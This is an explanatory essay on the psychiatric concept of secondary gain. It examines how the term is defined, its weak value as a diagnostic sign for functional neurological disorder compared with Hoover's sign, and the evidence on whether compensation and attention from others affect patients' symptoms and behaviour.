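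Writers also disagree about whether secondary gain is conscious. O'Mahony, in *Ethereal and Material Gain*, says the term originally meant a conscious benefit. Fishbain tried to improve the definition in the 1990s, and according to Kutz, his version requires a demonstrable unconscious motivation. If the warehouse worker says openly that he is afraid to lose his payments, he has a conscious reason to stay on them, which fits O'Mahony's description but not Fishbain's. Wise (2022), in *The Importance of Secondary Gain*, defends the concept and adds secrecy to it, writing of patients' "covert motives" for obtaining money, attention, stimulant drugs or privileges at work and in their studies.

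Fishbain also published a list of the secondary gains that a person might derive from the symptoms of physical disease. It has seventeen entries, including:

- sympathy and concern from family and friends
- over-protective relatives
- the family's anger about the disability
- less hazardous work, or no work
- access to drugs
- keeping a spouse
- keeping the family's love
- a dominant position in the family
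- a means of contraception

Anger seems an odd gain, but Fishbain reasons that it could make the patient resentful and more determined to prove that he is entitled to his due. Sympathy is also on the list, so a patient has a gain whether his family is kind or furious. A patient who lives alone may still qualify by having a prescription or moving to lighter work. If an injured worker's wife stays with him, an examiner can count that as a gain too. Someone with a broken leg could easily meet four or five of the entries in a week.

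Fishbain's list summarized what other writers had called secondary gains, and he did not offer it as a test. It would be useless as a test because almost everyone who is ill would fit it.

His complaint about the lack of operational criteria, made in a 1994 critique and repeated later, follows from this. A rule could, for example, count a payment as a gain only if it stops when the patient recovers, and as an influence only if the patient's activity changes when the payment does. Two doctors who applied such a rule to the warehouse worker would have a fair chance of agreeing. Without one, the first doctor can record secondary gain because the worker receives a payment, the second can record none because he seems keen to work, and no further examination would settle which is right. Researchers have the same problem, since two studies of "secondary gain" may have measured different things.

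Fishbain did not solve this problem himself. According to Kutz, Fishbain believed an examiner could recognize behaviour that looks like the pursuit of secondary gain. That leaves the decision to the examiner's impression, which the criteria were supposed to replace. Later critics objected that his definition was still hard to apply and relied too much on a sharp division between conscious and unconscious motives.

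### What illness costs

*A Brief History of Trouble in Mind* (2020), a text from the psychiatric patients' movement, says that laypeople associate illness with loss, whereas psychiatry has identified two kinds of advantage in it. This criticism applies fairly to the older vocabulary, but later writers added the term "secondary loss" for what patients lose by being ill.

Suppose the warehouse worker earned 2,500 a month before his injury and now receives 1,500 in benefits.

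| | Before the injury | Now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 2,500 | 0 | −2,500 |
| Benefit | 0 | 1,500 | +1,500 |
| Total income | 2,500 | 1,500 | −1,000 |
| Position | Runs a shift | None | Lost |
| Company | Sees his workmates daily | At home most of the day | Mostly lost |

Overall, the man is 1,000 a month worse off, and he has also lost his position and most of his company. A doctor who counts only gains will record 1,500 a month and may wonder why he would ever want to recover. Kutz cites research suggesting that losses usually outweigh gains, and O'Mahony writes that secondary gain is for many patients "seldom a true gain".

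The benefit can still affect what he does, even though he is losing money overall. Staying at home would cost him 2,500 a month without it and costs him 1,000 with it. Suppose he would give up as much as 1,500 a month to avoid working with his back as it is. If he weighed only these amounts, he would go to work without the benefit and stay at home with it. He would be in the same pain, and report it truthfully, in both cases.

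The other losses can reverse this result. If his position and his workmates are worth another 600 a month to him, he loses the equivalent of 1,600 a month by staying at home, even with the benefit, and he will go back to work in pain. If his back is so bad that he can't work, the benefit affects his income but not whether he works.

Much also depends on whether he can recover what he has lost. If the warehouse has filled his job and the only work he can now get pays 1,600, returning to work would leave him just 100 a month better off, even though he is still 1,000 a month poorer than before the injury. Getting well would no longer undo most of his losses, which was also the problem for Freud's injured workman.

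Losses may even make a benefit matter more to the person who receives it. Kutz describes patients who feel they have lost so much that they deserve something back, and who become preoccupied with whether they have been treated fairly. A claim can also require patients to keep proving that they are ill. O'Mahony quotes the physician Nortin Hadler: "if you have to prove you are ill, you can't get well".

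Few researchers have tried to measure patients' gains and losses together. Kutz gave questionnaires to 52 people with chronic pain at a rural American hospital, expecting that their social roles would predict how gains and losses affected their quality of life. He found no significant effect. He suggested that the sample may have been too small, the measure of social roles may have been too weak, or gains and losses may matter less than theorists suppose.

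## Does secondary gain help to diagnose an illness?

Secondary gain could help a doctor tell whether a patient's weak leg comes from a stroke or from functional neurological disorder, even if it doesn't cause symptoms. For that, doctors would have to find it much more often with functional symptoms than with organic disease. If they find it about equally often in both, it doesn't help to distinguish them, however common it is. Worry about the leg, for example, doesn't help because it is common both in people with functional weakness and in people who have had a stroke.

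Useful evidence therefore has to compare the two groups, and there is very little of it. Fishbain looked for studies linking secondary gain to physical symptoms that disease does not explain, and found four. The one closest to a diagnostic test dates from 1966.

### Two patients out of seven

Raskin, Talbott and Meyerson tested eight psychiatric criteria that doctors were using to diagnose conversion, the older name for functional neurological disorder. According to Fishbain, they judged secondary gain to be present in 81 percent of the conversion patients and 28 percent of those with an organic illness.

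But the percentages come from very few people. The study had 50 patients, and only seven of them seem to have been in the organic group, so 28 percent would mean two patients. (Fishbain gives 26 as the size of the conversion group. This may be a slip, since the group appears to have had 32 members, and 26 out of 32 is 81 percent.) With two out of seven, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of gain in organic illness runs from about 4 to 71 percent.

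The researchers' definition of gain also matters. *Life events and escape in conversion disorder* quotes it as "gain from symptom solves conflict of precipitating stress". The woman whose arm went limp when she wanted to hit her father would fit this well, because her symptom settles the conflict that brought it on. Freud called that primary gain. The warehouse worker's disability payment would fit only if it resolved a conflict that had made him ill. A doctor who uses the 81 percent figure against a patient with an insurance claim is therefore citing a study that did not measure financial gain.

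The researchers assessed patients with a suspected conversion disorder and then waited for the diagnosis, which is better than searching old notes for gains. However, Fishbain points out that they relied on judgement to decide whether a gain was present, and they do not seem to have kept the raters blind to the diagnosis. They certainly didn't for another criterion, *la belle indifférence*, an apparent lack of concern about the symptom. A rater who already suspects conversion will probably look harder for a conflict that the symptom might solve than one assessing a patient with a brain tumour, and most people have such a conflict in their lives.

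### What the sign would be worth

Even if Raskin's percentages are right, they give only the chance that a patient with conversion disorder has a gain. A doctor needs to know the chance that a patient with a gain has conversion disorder, which also depends on how common the disorder is among the doctor's patients.

Estimates of the prevalence of functional neurological disorder vary widely, probably because the definitions of the disorder differ in breadth. Krem (2004), in *Motor Conversion Disorders Reviewed From a Neuropsychiatric Perspective*, puts it at 1 to 9 percent of neurology patients. *Functional neurological disorder*, a 2026 study of a Brazilian cohort, gives 5 to 10 percent of outpatient consultations, while *Differentiating cerebral ischemia from functional neurological symptom disorder* gives a third of outpatients and about 9 percent of inpatients.

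Take 1,000 neurology patients, of whom 100 have a conversion disorder.

| | Conversion disorder | Another illness | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain judged present | 81 | 252 | 333 |
| Gain judged absent | 19 | 648 | 667 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 333 patients with a secondary gain, 81 (24 percent) have a conversion disorder, so finding a gain raises the probability of the disorder from 10 to 24 percent. A doctor who diagnosed conversion disorder whenever there was a gain would still be wrong about three times out of four, and would miss 19 of the 100 patients who have it.

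The sign does better if a third of the patients have the disorder. It then marks about 457 people, of whom 270, or 59 percent, have the disorder, so the doctor would still be wrong about two in five of them. Most of the improvement comes from the higher starting rate, since a doctor who knew nothing about a patient in that clinic would already put the chance of the disorder at 33 percent.

Both results assume that 28 percent is the right figure for organic illness. If the true figure were 71 percent, a gain would raise the probability only from 10 to 11 percent. If it were 4 percent, the probability would rise to 69 percent. The study was too small to show whether gain, as Raskin defined it, is nearly useless or quite a good sign.

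A looser definition makes secondary gain less useful as a diagnostic sign. A doctor who counts everything on Fishbain's list of seventeen gains will find secondary gain in nearly all of the 1,000 patients, and the probability of conversion disorder among those patients will still be about 10 percent.

### "Hysterical" features after brain damage

Another way to test a supposed sign of hysteria is to look for it in people who certainly have something else. Gould, Miller and Goldberg did this in *The validity of hysterical signs and symptoms* (1986). They examined 30 consecutive patients whom a neurology service had admitted with acute structural damage to the nervous system, mostly from strokes, and looked for seven features that doctors commonly took as evidence of hysteria:

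- a history of hypochondria
- secondary gain
- *la belle indifférence*
- loss of feeling that does not follow the anatomy of the nerves
- loss of feeling for pain or vibration that stops exactly at the midline of the body
- a numb area whose borders change from one examination to the next
- "giveaway" weakness, in which a muscle resists at first and then suddenly yields

Every patient had at least one of these features, and most had three or four. A doctor who treated any of them as proof of hysteria could therefore have misdiagnosed all 30.

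The study shows that the features do not prove hysteria, but not that they are useless, because Gould and his colleagues had no comparison group of patients with functional symptoms. If stroke patients typically have three of the features and functional patients typically have six, the number of features could still help to distinguish them. The main result also covers all seven features together, so it doesn't show how often secondary gain in particular occurs after a stroke. It is probably not rare, because people in hospital with a stroke are off work and have visitors.

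In 1995, Chabrol, Peresson and Clanet compared 15 conversion patients with 40 neurological patients on some of the traditional features. They found *la belle indifférence* in 40 percent of the conversion patients and 60 percent of the neurological patients, the opposite of the textbook pattern. *Conversiestoornis* (Vermeulen and Willems, 2015), a Dutch review of the evidence for changing the diagnostic criteria, lists this study among those that found no difference between the groups in psychological factors shortly before the illness.

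Doctors worry most about financial gain, and researchers have counted it more often than other kinds. *A Review and Expert Opinion on the Neuropsychiatric Assessment*, which covers functional weakness and movement disorders, reports that between 24 and 55 percent of patients in various studies were receiving or seeking disability benefits. People with multiple sclerosis or Parkinson's disease also claim benefits when they can't work, and the review found no convincing difference in this between patients with functional disorders and control groups. It advises doctors not to diagnose a functional disorder from a patient's history at all.

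The evidence for other supposed links is even weaker. Krem mentions insurance claims and continuing care by a devoted spouse as associated with motor conversion, but describes the evidence as anecdotal.

### Events that illness could solve

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Life events and escape in conversion disorder* (2016), which tested Freud's idea that a symptom can get a person out of a difficult situation. The study compared 43 patients with functional weakness or other motor symptoms, 28 patients with depression and 28 healthy people, using interviews of two to four hours about recent events in their lives.

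A panel then rated how much developing a symptom such as weakness could have eased each event. Bullying by a boss might score highly, because weakness could keep the person away from work. A partner's death from a heart attack would score nothing, however terrible it was, because no illness could undo it. The panel did not know which group each person belonged to, so its ratings are more trustworthy than Raskin's.

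In the month before their symptoms began, 53 percent of the functional patients experienced at least one event with high potential for escape, compared with 14 percent of the depressed patients in the month before their depression and none of the healthy people in the last month of the period studied. The events also became more frequent as the onset approached. *Conversion disorder and the trouble with trauma* (Kanaan and Craig, 2019), written by two researchers who worked on the study, argues that this timing makes a causal link more likely. It also describes a patient whose symptoms started at the moment her partner announced he was leaving her.

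This is a much better study than Raskin's, and it makes the idea of escape harder to dismiss. But it had no group with neurological disease, so a neurologist can't use it to distinguish functional weakness from a stroke. Stressful events are also common before strokes and relapses of multiple sclerosis, though the authors say that the rates in comparable studies were considerably lower. Vermeulen and Willems cite an older study of 153 neurology inpatients, in which about 20 percent of both the patients with a conversion disorder and those with another neurological diagnosis had been under some kind of stress before falling ill. Memory may also have widened the gap between patients and healthy volunteers a little, because someone whose legs suddenly stop working has more reason to go back over the previous few days.

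The study measured an opportunity that existed before the illness, which Freud in 1923 would have called the external part of primary gain. It did not examine whether patients later received sick pay or help with shopping. In the month before onset, 47 percent of the functional patients had no high-escape event, so a doctor who required such an event for the diagnosis would have missed them.

Ordinary doctors would have trouble finding such events anyway. The clinical notes of 88 percent of the functional patients did not mention the events that the researchers considered most important. In a twenty-minute appointment, a doctor is more likely to notice the disability payment, for which the evidence is far weaker.

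Two other studies that Fishbain found also support a version of the idea. Craig and Brown found that people with unexplained abdominal pain were more likely than those with organic disease to have gone through the break-up of a close relationship. House and Andrews studied functional dysphonia, a loss or weakening of the voice without structural damage. They looked for events in which the person wanted to protest but could not safely do so, and Vermeulen and Willems report that they found such events in 54 percent of patients and 16 percent of the control group. A larger study later repeated the finding and included patients with organic voice disorders, who are the right comparison group.

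Vermeulen and Willems doubt the explanation, since people with functional dysphonia can usually make themselves understood well enough to protest. Their objection doesn't remove the difference in the figures. Even if the explanation is right, the gain is very specific to the voice and would not justify treating benefits in general as a sign of functional illness.

### When the diagnosis turns out to be wrong

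Doctors who relied on this kind of reasoning could learn from their mistakes by following up their patients. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater did so at the National Hospital in London, a leading neurological hospital. *A Follow-Up of Patients Diagnosed as Suffering from "Hysteria"* (Slater and Glithero, 1965) reports their attempt to trace 99 patients who had left the hospital with that diagnosis in 1951, 1953 or 1955. They found out what had happened to 85.

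Twelve had died, four by suicide and eight from natural causes. The 73 survivors fell into these groups:

| What Slater and Glithero found | Survivors |
|---|---|
| The hospital had diagnosed an organic illness as well as hysteria | 19 |
| The hospital had missed an organic illness | 22 |
| Still no evidence of organic disease | 32 |

The hospital already knew that the first 19 patients had an organic illness. If we leave them out, it had missed an organic illness in 22 of 54 survivors, or 41 percent. That is a high rate, but people often overstate it by citing the study as showing that most diagnoses of hysteria were wrong. Some of the 22 are also debatable, because Slater and Glithero say that in most of them only the interpretation of the medical facts had changed, and another doctor might have interpreted some differently.

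Slater also went through the records to see what had persuaded the doctors, and described the results in a lecture, *Diagnosis of "Hysteria"*. Apart from a lack of relevant physical findings, the most common reasons were a large number of symptoms and some evidence of a psychological cause. Such evidence was about twice as common in the patients without organic disease as in those with it. Slater still thought it meant little, because trouble and frustration are so common at every stage of life.

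Doctors also relied on the patient's manner. A 43-year-old man went to hospital after three attacks of weakness on his right side, with vomiting and indistinct speech. Over the year he had become mentally slower and had trouble with his memory. According to Slater, his "breezy manner told against him", and the hospital diagnosed hysteria. He died ten months later of gangrene of the bowel caused by a blocked artery, and Slater attributed the death to vascular disease that the hospital had missed. Slater also criticized his own judgment. He had agreed with a neurologist that another man with an unsteady gait and leg pain was hysterical, and doctors at a different hospital later diagnosed multiple sclerosis.

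He concluded that the diagnosis of hysteria was "a disguise for ignorance and a fertile source of clinical error", and said nobody had shown that these patients had anything in common except being patients. That slightly overstates his own findings, since he had found psychological causes more often in those who remained free of organic disease. But the difference was two to one, even smaller than the one Raskin reported for gain, and would be a poor basis for telling someone that he does not have a brain disease.

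In a second, retrospective study, Gould and his colleagues examined who is mistakenly diagnosed with hysteria. Those most at risk were women, homosexual men, people with a psychiatric illness and patients whose circumstances offered a plausible psychological explanation. The last group is the most relevant to secondary gain. An illness that gets a patient out of a job he is unhappy in may seem to have a psychological explanation even when a tumour is causing it. Doctors were also particularly likely to mistake paralysis and movement disorders for hysteria.

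Later follow-ups found fewer errors. Watson and Buranen reported in 1979 that 25 percent of the conversion diagnoses they checked were false positives, in which a physical disease turned out to explain the symptoms. In *Systematic review of misdiagnosis of conversion symptoms and "hysteria"*, Stone, Smyth and colleagues (2005) reviewed studies from several decades. The average rate of misdiagnosis fell from 29 percent in the 1950s to 17 percent in the 1960s and 4 percent from the 1970s onwards. They thought this was probably due to better studies rather than the arrival of brain scanners. Krem gives a range of 5 to 15 percent, based on a handful of studies from 1990 onwards, so the exact figure depends on which studies one includes.

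Slater's results are therefore a poor guide to how often neurologists make this mistake today. Patients and their doctors can usually be fairly confident that a functional diagnosis will not later prove wrong.

This doesn't show that secondary gain is a useful diagnostic sign, though. Stone and colleagues reviewed whether the diagnosis was later revised, and doctors make that diagnosis mainly by examining the patient and ordering tests. A doctor could be right 96 percent of the time and still be wrong to treat disability payments as evidence. Testing whether secondary gain improves diagnosis would require comparing the accuracy of doctors who know about a patient's benefits with that of doctors who don't. The follow-up studies also detect patients with a functional diagnosis who turn out to have multiple sclerosis, but not patients diagnosed with multiple sclerosis who really have functional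 weakness.

### How the manuals dropped gain

Official diagnostic criteria once allowed doctors to count gain as evidence of a psychological cause. Under the DSM-III, the American diagnostic manual of 1980, doctors had to judge that psychological factors had helped to cause a conversion symptom. Any one of three findings was enough: the symptom was linked in time to a relevant event, it allowed the patient to avoid something unpleasant, or it brought support that the patient might not otherwise have received. The last two are gains. If a man's leg went weak and his wife took over the shopping, that could satisfy the requirement for a psychological cause, though the doctor still had to rule out a physical explanation.

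Using secondary gain to diagnose conversion disorder treats a consequence of disability as evidence about its origin. A man whose leg is weak because of a stroke may also be excused from the shopping. The same benefit could also suggest malingering. *Hysteria split asunder*, which presented the proposed DSM-III scheme in 1978, lists an obvious goal in the patient's surroundings as one of the features that distinguish malingering from conversion disorder and related conditions. Whether a pension suggested conversion disorder or fraud therefore depended largely on whether the doctor thought the patient was producing the symptom on purpose.

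The DSM-IV criteria for conversion disorder, published in 1994, no longer included primary and secondary gain. They required doctors to find that conflicts or other stressors came before the symptom began or worsened. Krem complained that this requirement still had "psychoanalytic overtones" and was not specific enough to separate conversion from malingering. Fishbain also warned that psychiatrists using the psychological criteria could still diagnose conversion in someone who had a physical disease.

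Before the next edition appeared, *Issues for DSM-5*, a letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, argued for moving psychological factors out of the criteria and into the accompanying text. The letter accepted that doctors can find such factors in most patients, but said there was no clear method for deciding whether a factor had caused the symptom. It also objected to requiring doctors to exclude feigning, because proving its absence is "arguably impossible".

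The DSM-5 of 2013 dropped both requirements. According to Vermeulen and Willems, its explanatory text stresses that neither *la belle indifférence* nor secondary gain is specific to conversion disorder, meaning that patients with other illnesses have them too. The current revision, the DSM-5-TR, keeps the same approach. *Improving care for patients with functional neurological symptom disorder (FND)* lists four criteria from it, none of which mentions gain. Doctors can record whether there was a psychological stressor, but the diagnosis does not require one.

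The manual's position on gain rests on less evidence than its position on *la belle indifférence*, which researchers have at least counted in both kinds of patient. Vermeulen and Willems say that there are no good studies of secondary gain, and that experts assume it is not specific. The assumption is very plausible, because many benefits follow from any long illness. Nobody had properly shown that gain works as a diagnostic sign, and that is a sufficient reason not to use it on patients, even without a large study showing that it fails.

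Kanaan and Craig think that removing the psychological criterion was a mistake, or at least premature, partly because they want to protect patients. Post-traumatic stress disorder has a recognized external cause, and they believe this spares patients some of the blame for being ill. They fear that without a similar account, conversion disorder will look like a neurological illness without a neurological explanation, and neurologists may go back to regarding it as feigning.

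This worry is reasonable, but it supports recognizing stress as a cause, and a disability payment does not protect a patient from blame. Kanaan and Craig also accept that stressors are hard to identify and even harder to verify as the cause of the symptoms. They want more and better studies, and say their own finding of plausible events in over 90 percent of patients needs replication.

### Looking at the leg instead

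The DSM-5 replaced the search for a psychological cause with a search for physical evidence that the symptom does not fit a known disease. Hoover's sign is the best-known example of such evidence, and a doctor can test for it in a minute.

When people lie on their back and lift one leg, they automatically press the other heel down into the bed. If a patient can't press her right heel down when asked, the doctor puts a hand under that heel and asks her to lift her left leg against resistance. The sign is positive if her right heel now presses down firmly. The nerves and muscles that push the leg down evidently work, even though she can't use them when she tries to. If a stroke had damaged the pathway to the leg, the heel should stay weak in both parts of the test.

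*Issues for DSM-5* gives two similar examples. A functional tremor in one arm may stop while the patient moves the other arm rhythmically, and a functional seizure may look dramatic on video while the brain's electrical activity, recorded at the same time, remains normal. In each case the doctor learns about the symptom itself without knowing whether the patient has a pension or an unhappy marriage.

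The idea dates back to at least 1922, when, according to Slater, the neurologist Henry Head insisted in a lecture that doctors should diagnose hysteria only if they found positive signs of it. One of his examples was a patient who had lost her voice but could still make a sound when she coughed. Researchers have since measured how well such signs work. Vermeulen and Willems cite a 2014 review that found enough data to assess 14 of them. For Hoover's sign, they give a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, which means that it was positive in 94 percent of patients with functional weakness and in only 1 percent of those with organic weakness.

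The calculation for gain can be repeated with these figures. This time all 1,000 patients have a weak leg, because Hoover's sign applies only to leg weakness.

| Patients with functional weakness | Sign | Functional patients marked | Other patients marked | Share of those marked who are functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | Gain, on Raskin's figures | 81 | 252 | 24% |
| 100 of 1,000 | Hoover's sign | 94 | 9 | 91% |
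| One third | Gain, on Raskin's figures | 270 | 187 | 59% |
| One third | Hoover's sign | 313 | 7 | 98% |

Hoover's sign does better mainly because it gives so few false positives, but it may be less accurate than these figures suggest. If its specificity is 95.7 percent, the bottom of the confidence interval, the share in the second row falls from 91 to about 71 percent. Neurologists may also have used the sign to make some of the diagnoses that researchers then tested it against, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Even so, the sign would have to be far less accurate than it appears to do as badly as secondary gain.

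Some physical signs of functional disorders are more reliable than others. Some doctors place a vibrating tuning fork on each side of the forehead and suspect a functional disorder if the patient feels it on only one side, since the bone carries the vibration across. Vermeulen and Willems give this test a specificity of 14 percent, so about 86 percent of patients with organic disease would also test positive. Gould and his colleagues looked for this sign in 1986, along with giveaway weakness, which had a specificity of 97 percent in the later review. A doctor can't know in advance which of these signs will work, and nobody has tested secondary gain nearly as carefully as the tuning fork.

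A positive Hoover's sign doesn't rule out a second illness either. Someone with multiple sclerosis can also have functional weakness, and *A Review and Expert Opinion on the Neuropsychiatric Assessment* stresses that one diagnosis does not exclude the other. The sign also doesn't show whether the patient is trying to move her leg. Someone feigning weakness might also press the heel down without meaning to. Vermeulen and Willems found no reliable test that distinguishes conversion disorder from feigning.

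## Do benefits change symptoms and behaviour?

Secondary gain can affect patients even if it is useless as a diagnostic sign. For example, sick pay might keep people at home for two extra weeks whatever their illness. The best case for the concept rests on evidence of such effects.

Fishbain and his colleagues collected that evidence in a 1995 review with 166 references. They found 24 studies of secondary gain and another 14 of reinforcement, the effect of rewards on behaviour, which was the basis of Fordyce's treatment. The review found consistent support for an effect on behaviour, although it also described many flawed studies and conflicting results.

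### Patients with and without compensation

Most of the research compares patients who receive or claim compensation with patients who don't. *Money Matters* (Rohling et al., 1995) pooled such comparisons for chronic pain. It identified 157 relevant studies, but only 32 gave usable figures for both groups, most of them on low back pain. Across 3,802 pain patients and 3,849 controls, compensation was associated with more reported pain and less benefit from treatment.

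The effect size, or gap between the two groups' averages, was 0.48 standard deviations by a conservative method and 0.60 by a less conservative one. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.48 means that a randomly chosen patient with compensation has about a 63 percent chance of a worse score than a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. The gap is large enough to matter to an insurer, but the groups overlap far too much for a pain score to show whether a patient receives compensation.

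Another review called *Money matters* (Binder and Rohling, 1996) found almost the same effect, 0.47, in 2,353 people with closed head injuries. Patients with a financial incentive had more symptoms and disability even though their injuries were less severe, and the effect was particularly strong after mild injuries. The true gap in these studies may be larger because, as Harris (2006) points out in *The Association Between Compensation and Outcome After Injury*, the review counted three studies with no reported difference as zero but left out studies that reported a difference without giving enough figures.

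Harris, an Australian orthopaedic surgeon, published a much larger review of surgery with his colleagues in 2005. They found 211 papers that compared results in patients with and without compensation. Of these, 175 reported worse results with compensation, and one reported better results. They could pool 129 of the papers, covering 20,498 patients, and found that the odds of an unsatisfactory outcome were 3.79 times as high in patients with compensation. The association held across countries, operations and types of compensation.

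An odds ratio of 3.79 means that if 20 out of 100 patients without compensation do badly, about 49 out of 100 with compensation do. That is about 2.4 times as many, not 3.79 times. Studies that follow patients forward in time suggest a somewhat smaller difference, with roughly double the risk for patients with compensation.

Some individual studies found no difference in pain. *The role of compensation in chronic pain* (Melzack, Katz and Jeans) used a questionnaire in which patients choose words to describe their pain. According to Harris, patients with and without compensation scored about the same. *Treatment outcome in low back pain patients* (Jamison, Matt and Parris) covered 110 men with chronic back pain. Those with unlimited compensation tended to show more pain behaviour and use more medication than those with none, and physicians more often rated them as dramatizing their symptoms.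 The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because patients can show more pain behaviour and take more medication without describing their pain as worse. The physicians' ratings are the weakest of these results, since physicians who know that a patient receives compensation may be more likely to think he is dramatizing.

### Other reasons for doing worse

Nobody can randomly assign injured people to have an insurance claim, so the reviews had to rely on observational studies. In such studies, patients with compensation may do worse for reasons unrelated to the money.

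For one thing, sicker people have more reason to claim, which could also explain why the gap between claimants and non-claimants is widest after mild injuries. Suppose 1,000 people hit their heads lightly and 50 of them still have headaches a year later. If all 50 claim, but only 100 of the 950 who recovered do, a third of the claimants will have lasting headaches, compared with 5 percent of everyone who hit their head. People with a fractured skull are likely to claim whether or not they recover, so claimants and non-claimants will differ less. Even if compensation harmed nobody, it would then seem to do the most harm to people with the lightest injuries.

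Returning to work also depends on the job, since a back injury that lets an accountant work at her desk can stop a warehouse worker from lifting crates. Harris describes a study by Dworkin in which chronic pain patients with compensation responded poorly to treatment, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for who was working when treatment began. Harris objects that compensation might be one reason patients were not working, in which case this adjustment would hide a real effect.

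Patients with compensation may also get different treatment. In a Colorado study of thoracic outlet syndrome, in which nerves or blood vessels are compressed near the collarbone, people on workers' compensation made up 27 percent of the patients who had surgery and 7 percent of those treated without it. Uninsured patients made up 3 percent of the surgical group and 29 percent of the non-surgical group. If surgeons operate more readily when an insurer will pay, some patients with compensation will have operations that were unlikely to help them, which will worsen the average results for patients with compensation.

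Finally, a claim can bring years of delay, examinations and argument. Harris cites a study of surgery for carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve at the wrist, in which patients with contested claims did significantly worse than those with uncontested claims, who did about as well as patients without compensation. This suggests that the dispute did more harm than the prospect of money, though patients in a dispute may also have had more money at stake.

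Harris tried to separate these influences in New South Wales, where compulsory insurance covered people hurt in road accidents unless they were the driver at fault. One driver with a broken leg might therefore be able to claim while another with the same injury could not. He recruited 301 people with major fractures at 15 hospitals, and 232 completed a questionnaire six months after the accident. After he allowed for age, injuries, income and other factors, those who had made a claim were in no worse physical or mental health than those who hadn't, but those who had hired a lawyer were worse on both.

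In his survey of people who had suffered major trauma one to six years earlier, by contrast, making a claim, hiring a lawyer and having an unsettled claim were all associated with poorer physical health. The role of lawyers is hard to interpret in both studies, because a lawyer might make a client worse by prolonging a dispute, but someone who is recovering badly also has more reason to hire one.

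### When the payment changes

A stronger test is whether behaviour changes when the benefit itself does. Harris reports a study by Worrall and Appel of claims from 12 American states. A 10 percent rise in workers' compensation benefits was associated with 4 percent more claims and disability that lasted 9 percent longer.

This is good evidence that money influences behaviour, and it fits the earlier calculation for the warehouse worker. It doesn't show that the extra nine days are unjustified, because lower benefits may force people back to work before they have healed. Some of the association could also arise because legislators raise benefits in response to a rise in claims.

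A study of 348 American soldiers who had surgery on a disc in the lower back came closer to measuring health. The military paid compensation at standard rates, and the more a soldier could expect to receive relative to his usual income, the worse the result of his operation. A graded relationship is harder to dismiss than a difference between paid and unpaid patients. But because the rates were standard, compensation tended to be higher relative to income for soldiers on low pay, who may do heavier work.

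Changes in the law have affected far more people:

- **Victoria, 1987:** the Australian state made people with whiplash, neck pain after a collision, pay the first $317 of their medical expenses. Claims fell by 68 percent over three years, while workers' compensation claims, which the change did not affect, kept rising.
- **Saskatchewan:** the Canadian province largely ended the right to sue for pain and suffering after a road accident. Whiplash claims became less common and closed sooner.
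- **New South Wales:** the state cut payments for pain and suffering after minor injuries. Researchers then compared whiplash patients from before and after the change, and found better physical functioning afterwards.

The Victorian figures show only that people made fewer claims. Someone with a sore neck and a $200 medical bill no longer had any reason to make one. Critics of the Saskatchewan study similarly objected that a case can close before a neck has healed, but the study also found that patients whose claims closed sooner had less pain, fewer symptoms of depression and better physical function. The New South Wales result is the most useful of the three because it concerns patients' health rather than their claims. Together, these studies give some support to the idea that compensation can prolong symptoms as well as absence from work. However, a law that limits lawsuits also reduces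 conflict, delay and contact with lawyers, so the studies can't show that the money was responsible.

Lithuania seemed to offer an even clearer case, because people there did not receive compensation for neck pain after a collision. Researchers followed 210 people who had been in accidents and 210 who had not. About 47 percent of the accident group had neck pain at first. A year later, 4 percent of that whole group had lasting neck pain, compared with 6.2 percent of the control group. In countries that did pay compensation, studies had found chronic pain in 18 to 40 percent of people with whiplash.

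Studies of whiplash in Greece and Germany, where compensation was available, also found no significant long-term difference between accident victims and other people. A lack of compensation may therefore not explain the similar result in Lithuania. The researchers there suggested that expectation might matter more. A person who has never heard of chronic whiplash may pay less attention to a stiff neck, or blame it on something other than the accident.

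### Attentive spouses and hidden hopes

Attention from a spouse may also have an effect. In a 1980 experiment, Block, Kremer and Gaylor asked hospital patients with chronic pain to rate their pain twice, once when they believed their spouse was watching and once when they believed a ward clerk was. Patients who described their spouses as solicitous reported slightly more pain when they thought the spouse was watching, while those with less attentive spouses reported significantly less.

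The experiment compared each patient with himself, so differences in injury, job or income can't explain the result. It shows that an audience can change what people report within minutes, but not that the pain itself changed. The effect was clearer in patients who complained less in front of the audience. The warehouse worker, for example, may understate his pain when his wife is in the room if she has stopped listening.

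Studies outside the laboratory have more trouble separating the effects of sympathy from its causes. A wife may be attentive because her husband is in severe pain, so a correlation between spouses' attention and their partners' pain would not show that attention made the pain worse.

The South London somatization study, which Craig and his colleagues published in 1994, looked for possible gains before an illness began. It divided patients with bodily complaints into those with and without organic disease. It also used the life-event ratings that Fishbain criticized for measuring opportunities rather than motives. According to Fishbain, "somatizers", who express distress through bodily symptoms, were more likely to have had at least one event with potential for gain in the 38 weeks before they fell ill. So were "psychologizers", whose distress is more openly psychological. A chance of gain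 therefore did not seem to lead specifically to bodily symptoms, though anxiety can also get someone excused from work.

Van Egmond and Kummeling (2002), in *A blind spot for secondary gain affecting therapy outcomes*, avoided Fishbain's objection by asking patients directly what they hoped to get. In their anonymous survey at a Dutch psychiatric outpatient department, 70 of 166 patients (42.2 percent) expected some specific benefit from being in therapy. These patients were significantly more likely to do badly in treatment. Patients had told a psychiatrist about the expectation in only nine of 147 cases.

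In *Secondary gain as hidden motive for getting psychiatric treatment* (2005), van Egmond, Kummeling and van Balkom repeated the survey with less severely ill patients at a general hospital. The results were nearly identical. Of 99 patients, 41 expected a benefit and nine had told the psychiatrist.

Clinicians who defend the concept can fairly cite these surveys as evidence that hopes of gain are common and that psychiatrists usually don't hear about them. However, the questions were about the benefits of being in therapy, not of being ill. A patient who hopes that a therapist will support her application for a flat may have nowhere decent to live, and bad housing could slow her recovery whether or not she hopes to gain anything from therapy. Patients may also have failed to mention their hopes only because nobody asked about them.

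The table compares the main findings with the four things a doctor might mean by "secondary gain".

| Evidence | The patient gets a benefit | It influences behaviour or reports | It causes or maintains the symptom | The patient is feigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews by Rohling, Binder and Harris | Yes, or is claiming one | Some support | Weak support | No support |
| Changes in benefits and laws | Yes, or is claiming one | Strong support | Some support, where researchers measured health | No support |
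| Experiment with spouses | Yes, attention | Strong support, for reports | No support | No support |
| South London study | Only an opportunity | Weak support | Weak support | No support |
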